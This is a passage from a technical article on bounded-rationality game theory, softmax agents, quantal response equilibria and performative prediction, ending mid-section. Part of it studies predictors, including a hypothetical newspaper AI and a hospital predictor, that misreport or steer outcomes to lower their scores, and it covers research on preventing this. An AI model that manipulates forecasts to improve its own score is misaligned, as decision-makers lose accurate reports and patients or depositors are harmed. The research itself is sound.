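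The convergence can be extremely slow. With $c = 1/2$, the probability that the budget is too small is 1% when $\phi_i(J) = 10{,}000$. The largest budgets are then about $2^{(\log J)^{10{,}000}}$ steps. The theorem describes a limit of increasingly powerful players and gives little assurance about any player that someone could build.

### Mixed play from near-ties

In the running game, exact predictions would not work if the players split ties evenly. If Column predicted $p = 1/2$ exactly, H and T would tie, so Column would play H half the time. But then H would be worth 1/2 to Row and T only 1/4, so Row would always play H and Column's prediction would be wrong. In equilibrium, Column plays H a third of the time, which an even split cannot produce.

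Small errors and random advice can make a player randomise between actions. Suppose each player's programs estimate the opponent's chance of H to two decimal places and use that estimate to calculate the value of each action. As in the example with two programs per player, Row's advice has to randomise between the estimates 0.33 and 0.34, which are equally accurate only if $q = 0.335$.

To play H with this probability, Column mixes the estimates 0.50 and 0.51, and its advice gives 0.50 with probability 0.67. An estimate of 0.50 produces a tie, so Column plays H half the time, while 0.51 makes Column play T. The two estimates are equally accurate if $p = 0.505$, so Row's advice gives 0.34 with probability 0.505.

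More decimal places bring the players closer to the Nash equilibrium:

| Decimal places | Row's estimates of $q$ | Actual $q$ | Column's estimates of $p$ | Actual $p$ | Largest gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33, 0.34 | 0.335 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.505 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.333, 0.334 | 0.3335 | 0.500, 0.501 | 0.5005 | 0.00033 |
| 4 | 0.3333, 0.3334 | 0.33335 | 0.5000, 0.5001 | 0.50005 | 0.00003 |

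The prediction errors shrink, but the players keep mixing at nearly the same rates. Row's play is random only because its advice is random. If Row's advice gave 0.34 more often, $p$ would rise, 0.51 would become Column's most accurate estimate, and Column would always play T. Row also needs a newly drawn advice string for each game, because if it reused one string in a long series of games, Column could notice that Row always played the same action.

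Random advice makes no such difference when one action is clearly better. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, if utility is scaled so that 0 years in prison is 1 and 6 years is 0, confessing is better by at least 1/12 (about 0.083), whatever the other prisoner does. If every estimate is within 0.04 of the correct value, both prisoners confess regardless of the advice they draw.

### Does the result apply to large games?

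Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Reflective Oracles*, commented on the post that he found the theorem statements "quite hard to follow", but he thought the approach looked roughly right and would be better to work with than reflective oracles. He thought any new complications would represent real phenomena that the oracle's simplifying assumptions had hidden. He also thought the result might interest computer scientists, since no known polynomial-time algorithm finds approximate Nash equilibria in general games, and it is therefore unclear what extremely rational players would do in a game whose equilibrium they could not compute.

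Christiano asked whether the theorem kept the strategy sets constant while the players' resources grew. If so, he expected the players to approach a Nash equilibrium only once their resources were exponential in the size of the game. Kosoy confirmed that the number of strategies stays constant and said the difficulty comes from how the payoffs depend on $x$. The theorem therefore does not show how the required resources grow with the number of strategies. Kosoy added that they grow more slowly than exponentially with the size of the game, because an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an approximate equilibrium in time about $N^{\log N/\varepsilon^2}$, where $N$ is the number of actions per player and $\varepsilon$ is the most any player can gain by deviating.

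Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003) support this figure in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*. They take an exact equilibrium of a two-player game and draw $m$ actions at random from each player's strategy. Each player then chooses uniformly from its own sample. If $m$ is at least $12 \ln N/\varepsilon^2$, there is a positive probability that neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Some pair of samples must therefore work, and an exhaustive search can find one even if the exact equilibrium is unknown. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the search takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

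For two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each sample contains 83,178 actions. Only the number of H's matters, so there are about 7 billion pairs, which a computer can check. With a hundred actions per player, there are more than $10^{800}$ pairs. The method also extends to more players if the number of players stays fixed as $N$ grows.

A much faster algorithm is unlikely to exist. Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. In a typical PPAD problem, the input is one end of a path in an enormous graph, with a way to step forwards and backwards, and the task is to find another end. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) proved that no algorithm can find approximate equilibria in time polynomial in both $N$ and $1/\varepsilon$, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

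This left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for each fixed $\varepsilon$. In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Rubinstein (2016) showed that for some constant $\varepsilon$, the running time has to be nearly $N^{\log N}$ if the path problem takes nearly exponential time, an assumption nobody has proved. If it holds, there is no polynomial-time algorithm for that $\varepsilon$, although theoretical computer scientists tend to expect one whenever they see a quasi-polynomial algorithm, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) remarks.

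Christiano's worry about exponential resources is more justified when $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the game grows. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, the exponent in the Lipton-Markakis-Mehta bound is about $N \log N$. Golowich (2026) argues in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* that no algorithm can do substantially better than the bound when $\varepsilon$ shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{N}$. Earlier methods had ruled out only exponents below about $\log N/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the new result raises the factor multiplying $\log N$ from about 100 to about 10,000. The result depends on unproved conjectures about PPAD, and its proof is very recent. Golowich used an AI model, GPT-5.6-sol ultra, to generate the results.

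These lower bounds are consistent with Kosoy's theorem, which assumes a fixed number of actions and advice supplied in advance. But finding that advice may be a large equilibrium problem. In the existence proof of *Reflection with optimal predictors*, a predictor with budget $k$ chooses among $k$ advice strings, so it has more pure strategies as its budget grows, even when its agent has only two actions.

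## Agents that randomise by predicted utility

Maximisers in the running game randomise mainly through their advice. The second half of *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* is about agents designed to randomise. A softmax agent, which Kosoy calls a thermalizer, gives every action some probability and gives more to actions with higher predicted utility.

### The softmax rule maximises free utility

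A softmax agent has a temperature $T > 0$ and plays action $a$ with probability

$$\theta(a) = \frac{2^{u(a)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b 2^{u(b)/T}$$

where $u(a)$ is the predicted utility of $a$. ($T$ now stands for temperature and $H$ for entropy, so the two actions go by their names, heads and tails.) An advantage of $T$ in predicted utility doubles an action's odds. If heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.5, an agent with a temperature of 0.1 plays heads two times out of three. At a temperature of 0.01 it plays heads 99.9% of the time, and at 10 it is close to flipping a fair coin.

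The entropy of a mixed strategy $\rho$ is $H(\rho) = -\sum_a \rho(a) \log_2 \rho(a)$, measured in bits. It is 0 for an agent that always takes the same action, 1 for a fair coin, and at most $\log_2 |A|$ for an agent with $|A|$ actions. The free utility of $\rho$ is

$$F(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_\rho[u] + T\,H(\rho)$$

The name is an analogy with free energy in physics, which is energy minus temperature times entropy.

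To see that the softmax rule maximises free utility, take the logarithm of its definition and solve for $u(a)$:

$$u(a) = T \log_2 \theta(a) + T \log_2 Z$$

Substituting this into $F(\rho)$ gives

$$F(\rho) = T \log_2 Z - T \sum_a \rho(a) \log_2 \frac{\rho(a)}{\theta(a)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \theta)$, which measures how far $\rho$ is from $\theta$. It is never negative and is 0 only if the two are equal. So $\theta$ is the unique best strategy, and any other strategy has a free utility lower by exactly $T$ times its divergence from $\theta$. With values of 0.6 and 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, the softmax strategy has a free utility of about 0.658, compared with 0.65 for a fair coin and 0.6 for always playing heads.

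### No efficient deviation gains much free utility

This derivation concerns predicted utility. Most of the argument for maximisers carries over to true utility, since the predicted and true utilities of any efficient policy are nearly equal on average. The entropy term does not have to be predicted, because it depends only on the agent's own probabilities.

Random advice adds a complication. Each advice string gives slightly different estimates and therefore a slightly different softmax strategy. The agent's overall strategy is the average of these, which is generally not a softmax strategy itself. Kosoy controls the difference with a bound on how far apart two softmax strategies can be when they come from estimates $u_1$ and $u_2$:

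$$D_{KL}(\theta_1 \,\|\, \theta_2) \le \frac{1}{T} \sum_a |u_1(a) - u_2(a)|$$

Estimates from two draws of advice nearly agree on average, so the agent's overall strategy is close to the softmax strategy for its average estimates. The loss of free utility is $T$ times the divergence, and this factor of $T$ cancels the $1/T$. The argument takes one more square root than the argument for maximisers, so if the predictors are within $10^{-8}$ of optimal, the bound on the loss is on the order of 0.01 for a softmax agent, compared with 0.0001 for a maximiser. The theorem also allows a small rounding error, since a program that flips finitely many coins cannot produce most softmax probabilities exactly.

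In a game, each player's target is again the expected utility of an action when the other players follow their own strategies, which are now softmax strategies. Let $s$ be the resulting strategy profile and $B$ an efficient deviation for player $i$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(x; s(x)) + T_i H(s_i(x))\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(x; B(x), s_{-i}(x)) + T_i H(B(x))\right] - \varepsilon_i(J)$$

where $\varepsilon_i(J)$ tends to 0 as the problem size $J$ grows. The deviation has to respect the same resource limits as in the theorem for maximisers. The players can have different temperatures, and these can change with $J$ as long as they stay bounded. The entropy is calculated separately for each $x$, so a player who plays heads on half the strings and tails on the rest by a fixed rule gets no credit for randomness.

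Since entropy lies between 0 and $\log_2 |A_i|$, no efficient deviation can raise player $i$'s ordinary utility by more than $T_i \log_2 |A_i| + \varepsilon_i(J)$. At low temperatures, the players are therefore close to the bounded Nash equilibrium that maximisers reach. The general existence theorem covers every reflective system, so random advice is enough to guarantee that suitable predictors exist at any positive temperature.

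### Gradual choices make deterministic advice sufficient

When Row's estimate of $q$, the chance that Column plays heads, rises from 0.33 to 0.34, a maximiser switches from tails to heads. A softmax agent with a temperature of 0.1 raises its probability of heads from 0.491 to 0.517. With a temperature of 0.001, it raises that probability from 0.03 to 0.999, which is nearly as abrupt as the maximiser's switch.

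Maximisers violate the Hölder condition, under which short deterministic advice suffices. To check it for softmax agents, suppose only player $j$'s predictor changes, and consider the effect on another player's target:

1. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the target changes by at most the total variation distance between $j$'s old and new strategies. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions.
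2. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of this distance is at most half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the strategies.
3. The divergence is at most the sum of the changes in $j$'s estimates, divided by $T_j$.
4. The average size of those changes is at most $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the mean squared change in the predictions.

Together, these steps give

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{change in target})^2\right] \le \frac{|A_j|}{2T_j} \sqrt{D}$$

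which is the Hölder bound $c D^\alpha$ with $\alpha = 1/2$ and $c = |A_j|/(2T_j)$. If several predictors change, we can change them one at a time and add up the effects.

A softmax agent given deterministic advice gets its randomness from its own coin flips, so Row can keep one advice string through a long series of games without becoming predictable.

The constant $c$ grows as the temperature falls. For two players with two actions each, a direct calculation gives a tighter bound than the proof. The probability of heads changes by at most $\ln 2/(4T)$ times the change in the difference between the two estimates, so the condition also holds with $\alpha = 1$ and $c = (\ln 2)^2/(4T^2)$, or about $0.12/T^2$. The table shows how far a target can move, in root mean square, if the predictions move by 0.01.

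| Temperature | Bound from the proof | Bound from the direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.001 | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means that the formula gives more than 1, which is no restriction on a target between 0 and 1.

### How fast the temperature can fall

Any constant temperature satisfies the theorem on deterministic advice. If the temperature falls as $J$ grows, Kosoy requires

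$$\frac{1}{T} = O\left(\phi(J)^{1/4 - \epsilon}\right)$$

for some $\epsilon > 0$. Here $\phi$ is the function that limits the players' computing budgets, a scale that comes from Kosoy (2015), in *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes*. All players must share the same $\phi$.

The exponent comes from two square roots in the proof. Averaged over budgets, the predictors' optimality error falls like $1/\phi$. Applying the uniqueness theorem takes one square root, which gives $\phi^{-1/2}$, and the Hölder exponent of 1/2 adds another, which gives $\phi^{-1/4}$. This still has to shrink when multiplied by $c$, which grows like $1/T$, so $1/T$ has to grow more slowly than $\phi^{1/4}$. The direct calculation gives the same limit on $1/T$ because it avoids one square root but its $c$ grows like $1/T^2$.

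Ignoring constants, a temperature of 0.1 requires a $\phi$ of about 10,000, and halving the temperature requires a $\phi$ at least 16 times as large. The budgets then go up to about $2^{(\log J)^{160{,}000}}$ steps. If the temperature falls faster than this, the theorem's proof no longer works, but that does not show that deterministic advice fails.

### The running game at different temperatures

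With $p$ and $q$ again as Row's and Column's chances of playing heads, heads is better than tails by $(3q-1)/2$ for Row and by $1-2p$ for Column. If both players have temperature $T$ and predict each other accurately,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-(3q-1)/(2T)}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-(1-2p)/T}}$$

In the first equation, $p$ rises with $q$, and in the second, $q$ falls as $p$ rises, so each temperature has exactly one solution. At $T = 0.5$, for example, substituting $q = 0.4561$ into the first equation gives $p = 0.5635$, and substituting that into the second gives $q = 0.4561$ again. The last two columns show how much ordinary utility each player could gain by switching to its better action while the other kept mixing.

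| Temperature | $p$ | $q$ | Row's possible gain | Column's possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5397 | 0.4863 | 0.106 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.5635 | 0.4561 | 0.080 | 0.058 |
| 0.1 | 0.5445 | 0.3505 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.5050 | 0.3335 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.3333 | 0 | 0 |

At low temperatures, Column has to play heads about a third of the time to keep Row close to indifferent. Column's odds of heads to tails are then one to two, so tails has to be better than heads for Column by about $T$. This difference is $2p - 1$, so Row plays heads with probability $p \approx 1/2 + T/2$. Row's slight lean towards heads makes Column mix at the right rate, and neither player has to detect an exact tie.

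### The same equation as a theory of human play

Two decades before Kosoy's post, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) reached the same fixed point by studying human behaviour in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. Their players choose according to relative expected utility, with some error, and assume that other players do so too. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of strategies consistent with this assumption. In the logit version, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\lambda u(a)}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means less error. This is the softmax rule with $\lambda = \ln 2/T$, so temperatures of 0.5 and 0.1 correspond to $\lambda \approx 1.39$ and $\lambda \approx 6.93$.

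Researchers usually interpret the logit rule as describing a player who sees each action's expected utility plus a random error and takes the action that looks best. The error represents either the player's mistakes or influences the researcher cannot observe. A softmax agent has no such error. It could always take the action with the highest expected utility, but it randomises because its objective also rewards entropy.

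McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to data from several experiments. *Doing statistical game theory*, a tutorial for the game-theory software Gambit, notes that one of their examples is an asymmetric version of Matching Pennies, like the running game. In such games, their model predicts different play from Nash equilibrium. Halving Row's prize for matching on tails turns ordinary Matching Pennies into the running game. This changes only Column's play in Nash equilibrium, but in the logit equilibrium Row also shifts towards heads, where the prize is larger.

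Researchers dispute how much the general theory rules out. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed that it can fit any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game, even under strong restrictions on the unobserved errors. The later *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* replies that the theory restricts the data strongly if choices obey four axioms, one of which is that better actions are more likely. In the running game, this axiom alone requires $p$ to be at least 1/2 and $q$ to be between 1/3 and 1/2, which leaves a twelfth of all possible pairs. Softmax agents with a common temperature are restricted much further, to pairs on a single curve.

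McKelvey and Palfrey also proved that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors vanish, and that in generic games this process selects a single Nash equilibrium. A path of logit equilibria starts near uniform play at a very high temperature and leads to the selected equilibrium as the temperature falls. If the two drivers get 1 for matching on the left but 0.9 for matching on the right, the path leads to both keeping left. Kosoy's theorem guarantees a solution at each temperature but doesn't select one, so at a low temperature the solution may be the one where both keep right.

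### The cost of randomising

The loss from randomising is at most about $0.4T$ for an agent with two actions and accurate predictions, but it can be much larger with many actions. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent is 1,024 times as likely to take an action worth 1 as an action worth 0. If it has one action worth 1 and 1,024 actions worth 0, it takes an action worth 0 half the time. To avoid this, the temperature has to fall as the number of actions grows, roughly in proportion to $1/\log_2 |A|$.

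A player who randomises incurs these losses if the other players' behaviour stays fixed. When everyone randomises, the players can end up better off. Take the prisoner's dilemma, with utility scaled as before from 0 for six years in prison to 1 for none. Softmax prisoners with a temperature of 0.5 each keep quiet about 42% of the time and serve 2.9 years on average, compared with 4 for maximisers. Each could do better by always confessing, so the improvement depends on both following the softmax rule.

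Randomising can hurt both of the drivers who get 1 for matching on either side. If the temperature is above $\ln 2/2$, or about 0.35, they choose too randomly to coordinate, so the only solution is for each to pick a side with equal probability, and they fail to match half the time. At a temperature of 0.1, they can both keep left 99.9% of the time. But they can also both keep right, or both choose at random, so the outcome again depends on which predictor system they share.

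Temperature also affects whether the players can find the solution by simulating each other to a fixed depth. In the running game, maximisers who do this only go round a cycle. Suppose both players choose heads at depth 0, and at each later depth each applies the softmax rule to the other's probabilities from the previous depth. At a temperature of 0.5, both probabilities are within 0.003 of the solution by depth 10, and they get closer at greater depths. At 0.1, the players fall into almost the same four-step cycle as maximisers. The method stops converging below a temperature of about 0.29. A solution still exists there, but the probabilities move away from it even if they start nearby.

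## Predictions that change what they predict

Row's and Column's predictors have to be accurate about behaviour that they help to produce. This accuracy is different from a good score, because a predictor whose predictions affect the outcome can also lower its error by making the outcome easier to predict.

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $p$ for some event, and the announcement changes the event's actual probability to

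$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p$$

The only announcement that comes true is $p = 2/3$, the fixed point of $f$. The expected squared error of any announcement is

$$(p - f(p))^2 + f(p)(1 - f(p))$$

The first term is the announcement's inaccuracy, and the second is the variance of the outcome.

| Announcement | Actual probability | Inaccuracy term | Variance term | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
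| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Announcing certainty makes the event 90% likely. This announcement is less accurate as a probability than the fixed point, but its expected error is less than half as large. Even announcing 0, which is off by 0.2, scores better than the fixed point.

### Stability and optimality

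Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if they influence their own target. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives rise to data $Z$ with distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's loss. The model is performatively stable if

$$\theta_{PS} = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

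and performatively optimal if

$$\theta_{PO} = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produced. It is optimal if no other model would do better when each is tested on the data that it would itself produce. In the example, 2/3 is stable and 1 is optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that, in general, neither property implies the other.

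Kosoy's consistency condition is a form of stability, because trying a rival predictor does not change the target. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) also defines stability relative to a limited class of rivals. It constructs predictors that affect the data but whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

Repeated retraining can find a stable model. Each new forecast is the best fit to the data that followed the previous forecast, so here $p_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.7p_t$. Starting from 1, the next forecasts are 0.9, 0.83 and 0.781, and after ten rounds they are within 0.01 of 2/3. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. With squared error and a single announced probability, the slope of $f$ must stay below 1 in absolute value.

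Without such a limit, a stable model may not exist. If the traffic office in the bridge example retrained on each new delay, its forecasts would alternate forever between 0.2 and 0.8.

Finding the optimum can be harder. The error in the example is $0.2 + 0.3p - 0.4p^2$, which is concave, so a forecaster who starts below 0.375 and reduces the error in small steps ends up at 0 instead of the optimum, 1. Perdomo and colleagues show that the error can be concave even when retraining converges.

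### Proper scoring rules do not guarantee fixed points

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that proper scoring rules do not guarantee honesty when predictions influence the outcomes they predict. For every strictly proper rule and every fixed point with no probability equal to 0 or 1, there is a response function $f$ that has only that fixed point but under which a different prediction scores better. The slope of $f$ can be below 1, so the failure does not require predictions to have a large influence on the world.

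Nor is it a rare exception. At a fixed point, a small change in the announcement has almost no direct cost, because the inaccuracy term is flat there. But it also changes the variance of the outcome, and for squared error the total error changes at the rate

$$f'(p)(1 - 2p)$$

This is zero only if the announcement has no local influence or the event is exactly 50% likely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the scoring rule is smooth and the response is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, such a fixed point has probability 0 of being optimal.

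They also bound the inaccuracy. If the slope of $f$ is at most $L$, the best announcement under squared error differs from the resulting probability by at most $L/2$. If $L < 1$, it differs from the fixed point by at most $L/(2(1-L))$. Both bounds can be reached. For example, if the event has probability $0.625 + 0.25p$, the best announcement is 1, the resulting probability is 0.875, and the fixed point is 5/6, so the gaps are 1/8 and 1/6, equal to the bounds. For the first example, with a slope of 0.7, the second bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

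A different scoring rule can fix the problem for yes-or-no events if the person who designs it knows how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. One such rule is

$$S(p,y) = e^{Kp}\left(y - p + \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. With $K = 70$, the best announcement in the first example is 0.7, which makes the event 69% likely. But a small mistake when the true probability is 2/3 costs over 100,000 times as much as the same mistake when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all responses of a given strength.

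In simulations with five outcomes, the best announcement was found within the time limit for 948 of 1,000 randomly generated linear responses. On average, the announced probabilities were a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the actual ones and 0.15 from the fixed point.

Score-seeking can be more dangerous when there are several fixed points. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and the forecast affects whether readers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. But the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely, even though the AI could have accurately forecast 10%.

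### Whether training produces score-seeking

Ordinary training on past data does not necessarily reward these effects. *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a model trained to predict its surroundings would settle on the fixed point where it scored best, but its author later withdrew this claim. If the model gives 70% to fixed point A and 30% to fixed point B, then A occurs in 70% of the data, and training does not push the model towards B even if B is easier to predict. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more broadly that all learners with sublinear regret, meaning that their average loss approaches that of the best single model on the same data, converge to stability.

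Score-seeking can still arise in other ways. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) mentions models that search for the prediction with the best expected score, and selection among many models. For example, a company might test four forecasters, each in its own copy of the first example. One always announces 0, and the others always announce 1/2, 2/3 and 1 respectively. If the company kept the forecaster with the lowest error, it would keep the one that announces 1.

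### Separate predictions for each action

A stable prediction can also be useless for making decisions. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. Their risk was low because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. If a hospital used the prediction to send them home, more of them would die. Zezulka and Genin instead recommend predicting what would happen under each treatment.

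Forecasting the outcome conditional on each decision can also remove the feedback. If a forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, then the chance of death given a particular treatment, for example, does not depend on the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct set of conditional forecasts always exists in this case. However, the forecaster can still influence which forecast gets tested by influencing the decision.

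Hudson describes a hospital in which one type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If a single predictor reports both figures honestly, the hospital provides the care, and the expected squared error is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. If the predictor instead claims that 95% die with extra care, the hospital withholds it, and the expected squared error on its honest figure of 90% is only 0.09. The predictor isn't penalized for the false claim because nobody observes what would have happened with the care.

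Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) for a single predictor avoids this problem. Rewarding the predictor according to the decision-maker's utility does avoid it, but someone has to specify that utility. Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of the outcome's variance from the squared error, so that a correct forecast gets the same expected score whether the case is easy or hard. This requires at least two observations of each action taken and doesn't check forecasts for actions not taken.

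### Predictors in competition

Hudson removes the advantage of easy cases by scoring predictors against each other. With $n$ predictors, predictor $i$'s expected score when the decision-maker takes action $a$ is

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_{j,a}, q_a)$$

Here $p_{i,a}$ is the predictor's report for that action, $q_a$ is the true distribution of outcomes, and $s$ is a symmetric, strictly proper score. The scores sum to zero. If $s$ is the negative squared error, the variance of the outcome cancels, leaving only the difference in accuracy.

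The decision-maker counts only the most favourable prediction for each action and takes the action whose prediction is best. The table applies this rule to the hospital with two predictors, A and B. Both report the true figures unless the table shows otherwise.

| A's false report | B's false report | Extra care? | A's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Yes | 0 |
| 95% die with care | None | Yes | −0.5625 |
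| 10% die without care | None | No | −0.64 |
| 95% die with care | 95% die with care | No | 0 |
| None | 95% die with care | Yes | 0.5625 |

When both predictors run down the care, either can gain 0.5625 by telling the truth, so the joint lie is not an equilibrium.

The general proof starts from the fact that an honest predictor never has a negative expected score, whichever action the decision-maker takes, because no report is more accurate than the true distribution. Since the scores add up to zero, every predictor must get exactly 0 in equilibrium. There are then two kinds of lie to rule out:

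1. Suppose somebody makes an action look better than the best action really is. The decision-maker takes an overrated action, and another predictor can report the truth about it without changing the choice, which gives that predictor a positive score.
2. Suppose somebody makes the best action look worse than it is. Another predictor can report the truth about it, the decision-maker takes it, and the honest predictor again has a positive score.

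Neither can happen in equilibrium, so the decision-maker always takes the best action and gets accurate predictions for it. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with these guarantees must have this zero-sum form, apart from an added term that depends only on the other predictors' reports.

### Predictions for actions nobody takes

Under the theorem, the predictors have only a weak incentive to be honest about the remaining actions. For example, both could say that 30% of patients die without extra care. The hospital would still provide it, and neither predictor would gain by correcting the figure to 90%.

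One way to prevent this is, whenever the predictions differ on some action, to take such an action. If B then reported 90%, the hospital would withhold the care, and B would gain 0.36. The only equilibrium is then for the predictors to be honest about every action. But real predictors' predictions always differ slightly, so this rule would choose actions more or less at random.

Hudson's other method is to randomise between acceptable actions. Earlier work required a positive probability for every action, including disastrous ones. With competing predictors, the decision-maker can randomise only among actions it would be willing to try if it knew the truth, and all predictions for those actions are then accurate in equilibrium. The incentive to predict an action's outcome accurately is weak when the action has a small probability. If the hospital withheld care from 5% of patients, B would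 gain only 0.018 on average by correcting its prediction from 30% to 90%.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities for every action. It also assumes that each predictor maximises its own expected score while taking the others' reports as given, and that the decision-maker follows the announced rule even when the predictions conflict.

Shared knowledge is the most demanding of these assumptions. Suppose both predictors know that an old drug has a death rate of 20%. The rate for a new drug is either 1% or 37%, with equal probability, and only A has seen the test result that shows which. B honestly reports the average, 19%. If the test shows 37%, the hospital still chooses the new drug, because it uses B's 19% and ignores A's warning.

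Hudson proves a similar theorem for two predictors whose reports the decision-maker averages. In this example, averaging gives the new drug a rate of 28%, and the hospital correctly chooses the old one. But A can now gain by lying to steer the hospital towards the new drug, which A knows more about. If A claims that the old drug's rate is 60%, the old drug's average rises to 40% and the hospital switches to the new drug, on which A's honest 37% beats B's 19% by 0.0324.

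### Experiments with competing predictors

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. The decision-maker had a random utility function and chose actions with a softmax rule. The training gradient included the effect of each prediction on the decision, so manipulation could directly lower a model's loss.

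Hudson compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against an identical copy of itself, and in the other, against a copy slightly altered by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Ordinary training gave the most accurate predictions for the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy and utility kept rising.

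A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between slightly different versions removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training that ignored the predictions' effects. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference between using slightly different versions and using identical copies was not.

These results support the incentive argument, but only for a decision-maker who randomises, so they do not test the theorem about always taking the best action. Dropout also makes predictions differ by chance, whereas in the drug example A knows something B does not.

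### Simultaneous games

In a simultaneous game, replacing only Row's predictor does not change Row's targets, so a predictor judged on every action cannot do better than by predicting accurately.

Changing Row's predictor can affect Column's choice if Column sees the prediction, or reads the program that makes it, before acting. Row's predictor is then like the forecaster in the first example. Perdomo and colleagues compare performative optimality to a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and anticipates the other's response.

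The effect can also come later. If Column's predictor is retrained on Row's new behaviour, Column may act differently in the next game. If both agents use the same predictor, a single change affects both at once. For the two drivers who only want to match, the outcome a shared predictor is scored on has a variance of 1/4 if they choose sides at random and zero if they both keep left, so score-seeking would favour a definite side.

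Outside observers can also connect predictors. Rubi and Johannes describe two companies whose AI systems forecast semiconductor prices. Each system takes into account that people will see the other's forecast but assumes that nobody will see its own. In the first example, each would announce 0.2 plus 0.7 times the other's forecast. The only consistent result is that both announce 2/3, so together they reach the fixed point even though neither accounts for its own influence.

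Even in a strictly simultaneous game, a predictor can manipulate its own agent if the predictor's score depends only on the payoff that agent receives. Suppose Row is a maximiser and Column is a softmax agent with a temperature of 0.1. Row's predictor predicts a payoff of 0 for heads and 0.0005 for tails, so Row always plays tails. Column predicts this and plays heads 99.9% of the time. Row's predictor is almost exactly right about tails, but heads would have given Row 0.999 on average.

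If the predictor gave an honest estimate for heads, Row would play heads. The predictor's expected squared error would then be four times as large as when Row plays tails, because the prize for matching on heads is twice as large. Kosoy rules out this predictor by asking about both actions.

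## Causal, evidential and logical counterfactuals

Two agents with accurate predictions about every action can still reach an outcome that both dislike. Their predictors may be estimating the wrong quantity. A causal counterfactual holds the other agents' choices fixed, but there are two alternatives that don't:

- The evidential value of an action is $\mathbb{E}[u \mid a]$, the expected utility conditional on the agent taking it.
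- The logical counterfactual of an action is what would follow if the agent's algorithm returned that action wherever anyone ran it.

### Two copies of one program

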